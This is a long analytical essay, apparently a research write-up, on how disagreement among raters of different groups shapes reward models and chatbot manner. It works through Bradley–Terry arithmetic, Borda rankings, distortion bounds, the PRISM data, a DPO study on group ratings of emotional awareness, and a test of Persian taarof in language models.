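Suppose researchers want to know whether two groups differ in their taste for warmth. They could define a person's taste as the gap between the scores that the person gives to a warm and a plain reply with the same content. If they could measure this without error, the smallest difference between groups that they would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

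2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The result is in standard deviations of taste, which measure how much people within a group differ. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to pass that threshold 80% of the time.

With 750 people in each group, the formula gives 0.14. With 60 people in one group and 1,440 in the other, it gives 0.37, though the total is still 1,500. Suppose exactly half of the larger group prefers the warm reply and tastes follow a bell curve. A difference of 0.37 would then mean 64% of the smaller group prefers it. If the true figure were 58%, the study would probably miss the difference.

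Each comparison between a warm and a plain reply also contains noise. If the noise in one comparison has r times the variance of people's true tastes, and each person makes k comparisons, the smallest detectable difference grows by a factor of √(1 + r/k). The table uses r = 4, which is a guess.

| Comparisons per person | 750 against 750 | 60 against 1,440 |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement error | 0.14 | 0.37 |
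| 24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

With one comparison per person, the study could reliably detect a difference only if about 80% of the smaller group preferred the warm reply, compared with half of the larger one. The lack of a detectable difference by race in PRISM is therefore weak evidence that small ethnic groups have the same preferences as larger ones.

Collecting more ratings from the same people helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited comparisons, the smallest detectable difference for the group of 60 would be 0.37. Adding people to the larger group could never bring it below 0.36. Recruiting 300 people from the smaller group and 1,200 from the larger would lower it to 0.18. Recruiting raters in proportion to the population is therefore poorly suited to studying minorities.

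### Language, topics, samples and scales

A large enough study might find a difference between countries that has little to do with manners. Language is one possible cause, and there is no perfect way to remove it. If everyone rates replies in English, as nearly all of PRISM's participants did, some will be judging a second language and may not notice that a phrase is stiff. Letting people use their own language means that people in different countries rate different texts, so a low score in Japan could reflect clumsy Japanese.

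A similar problem arises when people choose their own topics, as they did in PRISM. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same messages, but those messages may not mean the same thing everywhere. For example, failing an anatomy exam is worse where students cannot resit it, and people there might want more sympathy for that reason alone.

Many datasets rely on crowdworkers, people who sign up for paid tasks online. In some countries, they may be younger, better educated and more used to American software than most of the population. An apparent difference between two countries could then come from a difference in their crowdworkers' age or education. Crowdworkers in different countries may also be more alike than the countries' populations are, which would hide a real national difference.

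Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented people. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to make the countries more alike in age, education, religion and other characteristics, and the gaps between countries barely shrank. But this method can balance only the characteristics a survey records. Their survey was also designed to cover nearly the whole adult population, whereas weighting a pool of online workers cannot add the views of people who never sign up for such work.

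A group's habits in using a rating scale can change the gap between its scores for two replies, as well as shift all its scores up or down. Suppose one rater gives a warm reply 90 and a plain reply 50, while another, who avoids extreme scores, gives them 75 and 55. Both may like the warm reply equally, but warmth adds 40 points for the first rater and only 20 for the second. If their groups differ in the same way, a regression will show a group-by-style interaction even if the groups have the same taste.

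Wightman and colleagues checked for this with an imaginary model that always chose the middle of the scale. Some social groups matched it better than others, which could only reflect how those groups used the scale, since its ratings didn't reflect any opinion. The habit was too weak to explain the study's main results, but it may have contributed to some of them. For chatbot replies, researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking people to choose between two replies instead of scoring each one, though a choice doesn't show how strongly someone feels.

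Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. If the two meanings were more common in different countries, raters from those countries would appear to disagree about a reply when they were answering different questions.

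### Small differences and a single model

Someone who thinks group differences matter could accept all of this and reply that even a small average difference is important when one model serves everyone. Suppose 53% of one group and 48% of another prefer warm replies to plain ones. Group membership then explains only about a quarter of 1% of the variation in people's choices. But the two groups have different majorities, so a developer who follows the majority of one group decides whether everyone gets a warm model or a plain one by choosing which group to consult.

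If each group has a million users and the model is warm, 470,000 people in the first group and 520,000 in the second get a manner they don't prefer. That is 50,000 more people in the second group, and it affects them in every conversation. The gap could also be wider where manner matters most. For example, two groups might agree about nearly all messages but disagree sharply about how a chatbot should respond to a death.

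By the same numbers, a developer would gain little by treating each group separately. A warm model for everyone would disappoint 990,000 people, while a warm model for the first group and a plain one for the second would disappoint 950,000, only 4% fewer. Those 950,000 people all disagree with the majority of their own group, so helping them would take a model that adapts to individuals.

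## What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

Developers usually pool all raters' labels to train one reward model, rather than choosing one group to consult. How much each rater's taste counts therefore depends on the arithmetic of training, which is simple enough to do by hand for a single pair of replies.

### The formula and the loss

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts scores into the chance that one option beats another. As Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell set it out in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), the chance that a rater picks the warm reply over the plain one is:

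chance of warm = e^r(warm) / (e^r(warm) + e^r(plain))

Here r is a reply's score, called its reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If d is r(warm) − r(plain), the formula becomes:

chance of warm = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99%. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends.

Training starts from the labels and works back to the rewards. Each label adds a loss equal to −log(the chance that the model gave to the reply the rater chose). The loss is 0.11 if the model gave that reply a 90% chance and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. Suppose a share p of the labels for this pair favour the warm reply, and write s for the model's predicted chance of warm. The average loss is:

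loss = −p × log(s) − (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

When d increases slightly, s rises at the rate s(1 − s), so the loss changes at the rate −p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, which simplifies to s − p. The loss is therefore lowest when s equals p. In other words, the model does best by predicting exactly the share of raters who chose warm. Solving for the gap gives:

d = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the log-odds of the pooled share. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, it is all that the reward model learns about the pair, and it does not depend on which rater gave which label.

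### Two groups and one score

Suppose group A supplies 70% of the labels and picks the warm reply 70% of the time, while group B supplies the other 30% and picks it 10% of the time. The share of all labels that favor the warm reply is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52.

| Labels from | Share choosing warm | Reward gap in favour of warm |
|---|---|---|
| Group A alone | 70% | +0.847 |
| Group B alone | 10% | −2.197 |
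| Both groups pooled | 52% | +0.08 |

The pooled reward model slightly favours warmth. But the average of the two groups' own gaps, weighted by their share of the labels, slightly favours the plain reply:

0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 2.197 = −0.07

The two answers differ because the curve flattens at its ends, where a stronger preference barely changes how often raters choose a reply. Each label counts equally, however strongly the rater feels. If group B came to dislike the warm reply more and chose it only 5% of the time, its gap would widen to −2.94 and the average gap would fall to −0.29. The pooled share would fall only from 52% to 50.5%, so the reward model would still favour warmth.

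*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes such a reward model as representing a "mythical user". Here that user picks the warm reply 52% of the time, which is typical of neither group.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give a more extreme example in *The Sign Estimator*. Seventy per cent of users prefer one option by a gap of 1, and the rest prefer the other by a much larger gap. Training favours the majority's option however large the second gap is, because the majority picks that option 73% of the time, and those choices alone make up 51% of all labels.

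They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, training gives more weight to the tastes of people whose choices are less predictable. For a given pair of replies, a person's weight is the chance that they choose one reply times the chance that they choose the other. It is 0.25 for someone equally likely to choose either, 0.09 for someone who picks the plain reply nine times in ten, and about 0.01 for someone who picks it 99 times in 100.

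### Are the gaps comparable?

The average of −0.07 is meaningful only if a gap of 1 represents the same amount of satisfaction for everyone. But the gap measures how consistently people choose, and people can be consistent because they read carefully as well as because they feel strongly. If more attentive reading had doubled group B's gap, halving it to correct for this would give 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 1.099 = +0.26, and the average would agree with the reward model.

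Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in value. Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear link between noise and demographic group, but their sample was small. Asking for scores instead of choices doesn't solve the problem, since Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

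The example also treats each group as if it were one person. Group A's 70% could mean that every member picks the warm reply seven times in ten, or that seven members in ten always pick it and the other three never do. In the second case, if group B is split the same way, the pooled 52% is the share of people who prefer the warm reply, and the labels don't measure how strongly anyone prefers it. A dataset with one label per rater can't distinguish these cases.

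The calculation shows that a reward model can favour warmth when a reasonable way of weighing the same people's preferences would not. However, the negative average does not prove that the plain reply is the better choice.

### How 52% becomes nearly everyone

A reward gap of 0.08 sounds harmless. Its effect depends on the next stage, in which the developer trains the language model to maximise:

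average reward − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and λ sets how heavily the developer penalises it. If the model can write only the warm reply or the plain one, the best solution is:

new odds of warm = old odds of warm × e^(d/λ)

The table assumes that the starting model writes each reply half the time.

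| λ | Replies that are warm after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 98% |

At λ = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. With a weak penalty, it writes the warm reply almost every time, including to members of group B, who would choose the plain reply in nine out of ten comparisons.

In a case this close, a small change in the rater pool can reverse the result. Warmth wins only if group A supplies more than two-thirds of the labels. If five in every hundred raters were replaced, so that group A supplied 65% of the labels instead of 70%, the pooled share would be 49% and the gap −0.04. With λ at 0.02, only 12% of replies would then be warm, which would change the manner that nearly every user gets.

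Chance could have the same effect. If the true share is 52% and the developer collects 100 labels for the pair, the plain reply will get a majority of them about three times in ten.

Real reward models are less precise than the formula. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on PRISM, and even the best picked the participant's preferred reply only about 65% of the time. The models also relied too much on simple features such as length. The warm reply to the student who failed an anatomy exam is three times as long as the plain one, so such a model might score it higher whatever the raters thought of its sympathy.

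One finding by Verhoeven and colleagues does fit the formula. When the choice involved partisan replies on controversial political subjects, the reward models tended to give the chosen reply a middling probability, even for pairs in their training data. Training should produce this result when similar pairs have conflicting labels, though the researchers offer this interpretation tentatively.

### Three replies and the Borda count

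When there are more than two replies, the reward model has to fit several comparisons using one score per reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what they took "better" to mean. They prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, a model trained on labels affected by hidden context ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the alternatives.

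Suppose 60% of raters rank the replies, from best to worst, as warm, formal, plain, and the other 40% rank them as formal, plain, warm. Every rater always chooses according to their ranking.

| Reply | Beats warm | Beats formal | Beats plain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Formal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Plain | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the formal reply first, although most raters prefer the warm reply to the formal one. The warm reply beats every other reply head to head, which makes it what voting theory calls a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the tendency to pass over Condorcet winners as one of the Borda rule's known failures.

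Some people would call this outcome an improvement, because everyone ranks the formal reply first or second, while 40% of raters rank the warm one last. Pooling therefore sometimes produces a compromise instead of the reply that most raters prefer.

But the compromise depends on including the plain reply in the comparisons, even though nobody ranks it first. If raters had compared only warm and formal replies, warm would have won by 60% to 40%. A developer can therefore change the preferred manner by changing which replies the same raters see.

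The majority could also get its way by lying. If it claimed to like the formal reply least, the averages would become 60% for warm, 50% for plain and 40% for formal. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, although a paid rater who will never use the finished chatbot has little reason to lie.

Their example of how pooling ratings can do harm is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of the users who rate it are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money. Training could reduce warmth in the same way if most users mildly prefer brevity while some are badly upset by a cold reply.

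They acknowledge that the opposite policy, giving full weight to strength of feeling, is also dangerous because it would let a small group with extreme tastes decide for everyone.

The Borda ranking agrees with average preference if people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every reply. This condition may well fail for warmth, since effusive sympathy probably divides people more than plain advice does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from choices alone, however many choices it has.

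The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an argument by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an unlimited number of replies, and the model itself changes as developers collect data. For example, a reply that opens with a kind sentence and then gives brisk advice might satisfy both groups.

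### How much pooling can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio called distortion. They assign each reply a value between 0 and 1 for each user, then divide the highest average value any model could achieve by the average the trained model achieves. A distortion of 1 means the trained model does as well as any model could, and 2 means it achieves half the best possible average.

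The results depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose the reply they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first about 99% of the time. With one comparison per person and many possible replies, no training method can then guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β) ≈ 2.5

Suppose, for example, that 9% of people value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining 91% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.04. At β = 5, every comparison comes out almost even, because the few people who nearly always choose A balance the many who lean very slightly against it. The labels therefore can't show that A has an average value of about 0.09, while each of the others has about 0.04.

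Standard reward-model training has a weaker guarantee. If nothing keeps the language model close to its starting point, the distortion at β = 5 is at most 6.4, the square of the unrounded figure above. With such a constraint, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as reward-model training.

The tie to the starting model can make matters worse because raters may compare replies that the language model hardly ever writes. Suppose raters mostly saw warm and formal replies paired with plain ones, but the starting model almost never writes plainly. The rewards for warm and formal replies would then mainly reflect how each did against plain ones, so they could rank the two in the wrong order. The language model would be choosing between those two.

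These ratios show that even a very large number of comparisons may not reveal what people would like on average. They are worst cases from contrived populations, so they don't imply that chatbots give users only a sixth of the satisfaction they could.

### Majority vote or every label

When several people label the same pair, a developer can train on every label or only on the majority's choice. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers often reduce varied judgments to a majority vote. This loses more information than keeping every label, because a 52 to 48 split is recorded the same way as a unanimous choice.

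Both methods favour the warm reply over the plain one, but voting exaggerates the preference. Suppose many similar pairs each receive labels from 101 raters, drawn at random from the 70:30 pool. The majority would favour the warm reply in about 66% of pairs, giving a reward gap of 0.65, compared with 0.08 without voting. With 1,001 raters per pair, the share would rise to about 90% and the gap to 2.2. A penalty strong enough to keep a language model trained without voting close to an even split could allow one trained with voting to become overwhelmingly warm.

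Training on all the labels and training on the majority vote can have opposite effects if the reward model learns one general bonus or penalty for warmth. Suppose the warm reply gets 52% of the labels for a failed exam, 52% for a missed train and 10% for a broken line of code, with equal numbers of labels for each. The warm reply gets 38% of all the labels, so a model trained on them learns a penalty for warmth. But it wins the majority vote in two of the three cases, so a model trained on those votes learns a bonus. The raters who were irritated by cheerful replies about code affect the first result far more than the second.

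Aouad and colleagues nevertheless defend a method that resembles voting. Their "sign estimator" replaces the usual loss with one that counts wrong predictions and ignores how confident they were, so the best prediction for each pair of responses is the one most raters chose. The method learns across similar pairs, so it doesn't need several labels for each one.

They prove that this recovers the population's average ranking if tastes spread symmetrically around the average. Standard training can still go wrong under that condition. The researchers didn't impose that symmetry when they tested the method on simulated users modelled on real people, but its predictions still disagreed with the population's average preference less often than those from standard training (8% of cases, compared with 12%).

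The worked example isn't symmetric, because no group prefers the warm reply as consistently as group B rejects it. Like the standard loss, the sign estimator would favour warmth there because more than half of the labels do.

With many datasets, researchers can't choose between the two methods. PRISM's participants scored replies to their own messages, so a typical pair of replies has only one rater and there are no votes to combine.

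### When the message reveals the group

A reward model's input leaves out the rater's identity but includes the message being answered. If group A always wrote in English and group B in German, the reward model could learn to score warm replies 0.847 above plain ones after English messages and 2.197 below them after German ones. Giving warm replies to A and plain ones to B would match 76% of their choices, compared with 52% if everyone got the warm reply. Dialect or topic could also reveal the group.

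Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give the simplest version of this argument in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Suppose two equally common types of user prefer opposite replies, each valuing the preferred reply at 1 and the other at 0. A policy that treats everyone the same achieves an average value of one half, while a policy that recognises the types achieves 1. The paper is about what a chatbot knows about its user, such as saved memories or custom instructions, but the same logic applies to clues in a message. The paper also proves that information unrelated to people's tastes can't improve on the worst case.

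When only some members of a group give a clue to which group they belong to, the reward model can fit the other members' preferences less well. Suppose half of group B's messages contain a phrase that group A never uses. The reward model can learn to favour plain replies after that phrase. Among the remaining messages, group A then supplies 82% of the labels, the share choosing warm rises from 52% to 59%, and the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.38. The model therefore favours warmth more strongly for members of group B who don't use the phrase than it would if nobody used it.

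If both groups write standard English, a message may not show which group its writer belongs to. "I failed my anatomy exam and I don't know what to do" could come from a teenager in Leeds or a 50-year-old in Mumbai who is retraining as a nurse. The reward model has to score replies the same way for both, and the share goes back to 52%. The same happens whenever raters judge messages that other people wrote, because the wording then reflects the writer's background rather than the rater's.

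PRISM suggests that a conversation's topic is only a weak clue to a person's background. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted what people talked about, after allowing for the type of conversation. They found that 11% of the links they tested were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. But 84% of the clusters of similar messages were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. Even people who sent the same message disagreed about the replies.

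Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on English conversations from India and the US in Community Alignment. Memorisation was unusually strong for labels from people with no more than a secondary education, which could be read as a reward model detecting a group. The researchers infer that the models memorised this trait through these people's messages and preferences, although their English proficiency and topics were no different from other people's.

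But the models did poorly on members of this group whom they had not seen in training. If the messages had identified the group, the models should have learned its preferences from some members and applied them to others. They may instead have memorised individual labels. Nearly all of these people had also joined in a second round of recruitment, so the trait could reflect how the researchers found them as much as their schooling.

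### Letting a sample choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to examine what happens when some people's ratings decide which model everybody gets. They analyzed UK and US participants separately. In each run, they drew a sample of people, found the language model that the sample scored highest on average, and measured how well that model suited various populations.

The researchers used seven kinds of sample. Four were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. The other three each had 100 people, with one limited to men, one to White people, and one to people aged 45 and over. The researchers drew each kind of sample many times, then looked at the results for the whole population and for the people the restricted samples left out.

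Small samples were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Samples drawn from one group tended to choose models that suited people outside that group less well. For instance, 100 American men were no more likely than a representative sample of 100 people to choose a model that reached any given level of satisfaction in the US population, and at some levels they were less likely to.

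The all-White samples appeared to do better than representative samples of the same size on average across the whole US population, but people who were not White fared worse. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the less representative sample. Perhaps the White raters agreed with each other more, so 100 of them identified the majority's favourite more reliably.

No sample of raters could have picked a model that most people would prefer most of the time. Even the most popular model in the US came first in only 45% of the opening comparisons in which it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25% or so expected if all the models were equally good, but the model would have come first less often against all 20 rivals at once.

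The differences in satisfaction in this experiment, like the regional rankings of the same models, may have had little to do with manner. The experiment is also about choosing a finished model, which is much simpler than training a reward model and then a language model on the sample's labels. Tests on fine-tuned models come closer to that process.

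## Training a model on one group's ratings

The most direct way to test whether a group's judgments change a chatbot's manner is to train copies of a model on different groups' ratings and compare what the copies write. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Their raters lived in the United States and Germany, the same two countries as in the research on sympathy cards, but they grouped the raters by gender, politics and race to train the copies, not by country.

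### What the raters judged

The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, 563 in the US and 525 in Germany (seven didn't give a country). Each person rated five responses drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, so a typical response had about three raters.

The users' messages came from existing collections of provocative or biased prompts, filtered for gender-related words. The responses came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small model without safety filtering. To vary its responses, the researchers gave it either no instruction or one of four: answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. Germans read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

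Participants gave perception ratings rather than preference labels. They rated toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical gender bias on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The study defines emotional awareness as correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, which is close to empathy. "Sensitivity and openness" covers thoughtful, encouraging responses and is closer to warmth, while toxicity includes rudeness.

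The messages are very different from one about a student's failed exam. In one, the user asks why women are such a pain, and the model replies that they are a blessing to humanity. The reply is kind about women but ignores the user's annoyance, so people could easily disagree about how emotionally aware it is. Participants also rated as toxic 20.8% of the responses they rated as emotionally aware. A response that sympathised with a user's contempt for women might be both emotionally aware and toxic.

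### What "44% higher" means

Ali and colleagues report that the odds of rating the responses higher on emotional awareness were 44% greater for Black participants than for White participants, and about 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but that figure is for sensitivity.) The differences in the ratings themselves are much smaller.

For this analysis, the researchers merged the five answers into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", then fitted an ordinal model. Such a model uses the order of the answers without assuming that they are equally far apart:

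log-odds of answering above a given step = baseline for that step + country + gender + age + politics + ethnicity + person + context

"Context" seems to mean the instruction behind the response. There are two steps, from "disagree" to "neutral" and from "neutral" to "agree". The 44% comes from the model's estimate that being Black rather than White multiplies the odds at both steps by 1.436.

Suppose a White rater has a 40% chance of agreeing that a response is emotionally aware. The odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 1.436 gives 0.96, which is a 49% chance.

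| Invented example | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| White rater | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Black rater | 27% | 24% | 49% |

If "disagree" counts as 1 and "agree" as 3, the average rises 8%, from 2.05 to 2.22. By the same calculation, if a liberal has a 40% chance of agreeing, a conservative has a 46% chance.

Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating in this study were 1.58 times White participants' for sensitivity, but 1.02 times for toxicity and 1.00 times for stereotypical bias. Conservatives showed a similar pattern. A general preference for the upper end of the scales may explain Black raters' scores in POPQUORN, but it fits these results less well. However, the researchers had screened out people who gave the same answer to everything, so they may have removed the participants most inclined to agree with any statement.

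Some groups may still be more lenient about emotional awareness specifically. Ali and colleagues instead link the result to research in which Black Americans pay closer attention to emotional nuance, but closer attention could equally make raters stricter.

### Germans and Americans

The supplement compares German and American participants, which is the most direct comparison on culture. Germans' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.08 times Americans', a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The published figures imply a plausible range of about 0.93 to 1.25 for this ratio, so a national difference as large as the estimated one between Black and White participants is unlikely. Country also had no statistically significant effect on ratings of the other four qualities.

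Age and gender made no clear difference to ratings of emotional awareness, though only 46 participants were over 60. The only clear age effect was that people in their fifties gave lower ratings for helpfulness than those aged 18 to 30.

This is decent evidence that Germans and Americans rated these responses about equally generously, but much weaker evidence that they want the same kind of sympathy. In the card studies, the two groups differed over whether to dwell on a loss or look past it, and a reader might consider both approaches emotionally aware. The German texts were also translations, so their tone came from a model writing in English and from translation software.

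The regression also gives only one average difference per group. Germans could have rated the responses written "as an empathetic person" lower than Americans did and the others higher, and the two differences would have cancelled out. Conservatives may have given higher ratings mainly to responses written from a Republican or patriarchal viewpoint. The data contain all five kinds of response, so adding a group-by-style interaction term to the regression could show whether the differences between groups depend on the kind of response.

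### From ratings to a trained model

Ali and colleagues turned the ratings into models in four steps.

1. They selected ratings from one group, such as White participants, and an equal number from the group they wanted to compare it with.
2. They paired responses, marking the one with the higher rating for emotional awareness as accepted and the other as rejected.
3. They used DPO to train seven models, of between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on these pairs.
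4. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mark each trained model's responses as emotionally aware (1) or not (0), then pooled the differences across the seven models.

Step 2 turns a rating of how emotionally aware a reply seems into a preference label. Tom, who finds sympathy from a machine presumptuous, would still rate the warm reply to the student as the most emotionally aware, so the researchers would train a model to write more of what he dislikes. A model trained this way can reflect what a group considers emotionally aware, but not how much emotional awareness the group wants.

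The paper does not report whether the same person rated both responses in a pair, but this probably happened very rarely. Even if the pool contained all five versions of every response, only about 2% of participants would have seen two responses to the same message. Most pairs would then compare one person's rating with another's, so differences in how generously people rate could decide which response won.

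Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings, meaning that GPT-4o-mini judged about five more responses in every hundred to be emotionally aware. The gap between models trained on liberals' ratings and those trained on conservatives' was similar, at 0.049. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's.

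The groups that gave higher ratings for emotional awareness produced the lower-scoring models. A group's tendency to rate all responses higher cancels out in paired comparisons, so the 44% can't explain the 0.046 by itself.

### Majority votes and averages

Several people rated each response, so Ali and colleagues could compare ways of handling disagreement. They compared these only for toxicity, so nobody knows whether the results hold for emotional awareness.

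| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest answer | −0.229 |
| Most common answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

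A simpler explanation is the small number of raters. When about three people choose from five answers, they will often tie, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority voting then amounts to picking one person's answer, which may be why these two methods performed almost equally badly. Averaging also leaves one label per response, but it uses everyone's rating and did nearly as well as keeping them all. Requiring agreement discards most of the data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses. A majority vote among 30 raters might perform much better.

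### Lenient raters and weak signals

A lenient group could produce a less empathic model without wanting less empathy. Suppose a strict group rates three responses 3, 4 and 5. A group that is one point more generous would rate them 4, 5 and 6, but the scale stops at 5, so it gives 4, 5 and 5. Both groups put the responses in the same order, but the lenient one has recorded a tie where the strict one recorded a difference. Its ratings therefore contain less for a model to learn from. (If most responses were near the bottom of the scale, leniency would have the opposite effect and reveal more differences.)

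The direction of the results fits this explanation. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. The stricter groups were White participants and liberals for emotional awareness, and women for toxicity. If strictness had no effect, this pattern would still appear by chance one time in eight.

The size of the gap is harder to explain. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by 0.083. If the gains from training on White and Black participants' ratings also averaged 0.083, a gap of 0.046 would mean gains of about 0.106 and 0.060, the lower 43% smaller than the higher. When Ali and colleagues cut the toxicity scale from five answers to two, training became only 18% less effective. A few extra ties at the top of a five-point scale should reduce its effectiveness by less than that.

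The toxicity scores provide another check. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness also reduced toxicity, by about 0.146. If Black participants' ratings were just a weaker signal, models trained on them should have improved less on toxicity too, by roughly 0.08 if both benefits shrank in proportion. The study was sensitive enough to detect the 0.035 gap between men's and women's models, but found no significant difference in toxicity here (p = 0.88). These rough calculations suggest that leniency is at most part of the explanation, though the two benefits may not shrink together.

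There is also little sign that Black participants' ratings were noisier than White participants'. Agreement on toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.44 among Black raters and 0.35 among White raters. It was 0.33 among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals, so noise is a more plausible explanation for the political gap. Ali and colleagues don't report agreement on emotional awareness. Agreement was low in every group, so it is misleading to speak of a "White" or "Black" standard that all members share.

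### The judge and the sample

GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness by a standard closer to one group's than the other's. Suppose one group counts a response as aware only if it names the feeling, as in "That's a horrible feeling", while the other also counts "Let's sort it out", because it responds to the student's panic. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to responses that name feelings, the first group's model would score higher, even if each group considered its own model more aware. The groups really would differ then, but the scores would not show that one model was more empathic.

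Two human experts checked 50 responses for toxicity and emotional awareness, and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average across the two measures. The remaining 15% is larger than the gap to be explained, which is under 5 percentage points. Fifty responses are too few to show whether the disagreements favoured one group's models. Agreement on a yes-or-no question can also be high by chance. Two judges who each answered "no" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of responses.

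The choice of participants may matter even more. The sample had 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. All seven models in a comparison learned from the same groups of people, so a few unusual raters could have influenced all seven. The low p-value for the racial gap (0.001) is therefore weak evidence that another 138 Black participants would produce the same result. Orlikowski and colleagues used a control with randomly assigned groups, but Ali and colleagues do not report one.

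The effects of race may also be hard to separate from those of country, because most of the Black participants presumably lived in the US, while the White participants probably included many Germans. *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, a workshop paper by Ali, Kocak and colleagues about a study of the same size in the same two countries, lists demographic imbalance among the main difficulties in collecting such data.

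### An experiment that could tell them apart

A better experiment would have each person compare two responses to the same message, which removes the effect of some raters being more lenient than others. Both groups would judge the same pairs. The researchers would then draw several separate samples from each group and several mixed samples, and train a separate model on each sample. New people from both groups would judge the models' responses without knowing which model wrote them.

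| Explanation for the gap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The lenient group's ratings were a weaker signal | The gap shrinks or disappears when people compare responses directly |
| GPT-4o-mini shares one group's standard | Each group rates its own models as at least equally aware |
| The original sample was unusual | The gap varies between samples as much as it does between mixed samples |
| One group's ratings really do teach more emotional awareness | New raters from both groups find that group's models more aware |

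Each person should also say which response they would rather receive, since someone like Tom would answer that question differently. To test the effect of culture, the study would compare Germans and Americans, and native speakers would write both versions of each response so that neither group had to judge a translation. Paying participants for the original study cost about $6,000, so ten samples of that size would cost around $60,000, not including training.

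## Whose politeness appears in reward models and AI raters

Researchers can also look for one population's manners by testing whether finished models follow norms from elsewhere. A model that fails such a test may have learned its manners from raters, but it may also have learned them from the text it was trained on before anyone rated it, its developers' written instructions, or other language models that did some of the rating.

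### Persian taarof

Taarof is the Persian convention of offers and refusals. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver in Iran may say, "Be my guest this time," and the passenger should insist on paying. Someone who thanks the driver warmly and gets out has taken a ritual courtesy literally.

In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on 450 role-play scenarios of this kind. Each scenario gives the setting, the two people's roles and an opening remark, and the model replies. In 70% of them, Persian norms call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee offers the chief executive a traditional drink and a refusal could seem disrespectful. The researchers took the norms from academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. GPT-4 judged whether each reply did what the norm required,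 and agreed with human judgments in 94% of 50 cases.

They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 from each of three groups.

| Who answered | Correct when taarof was called for | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60% | 87% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 82% | 91% |

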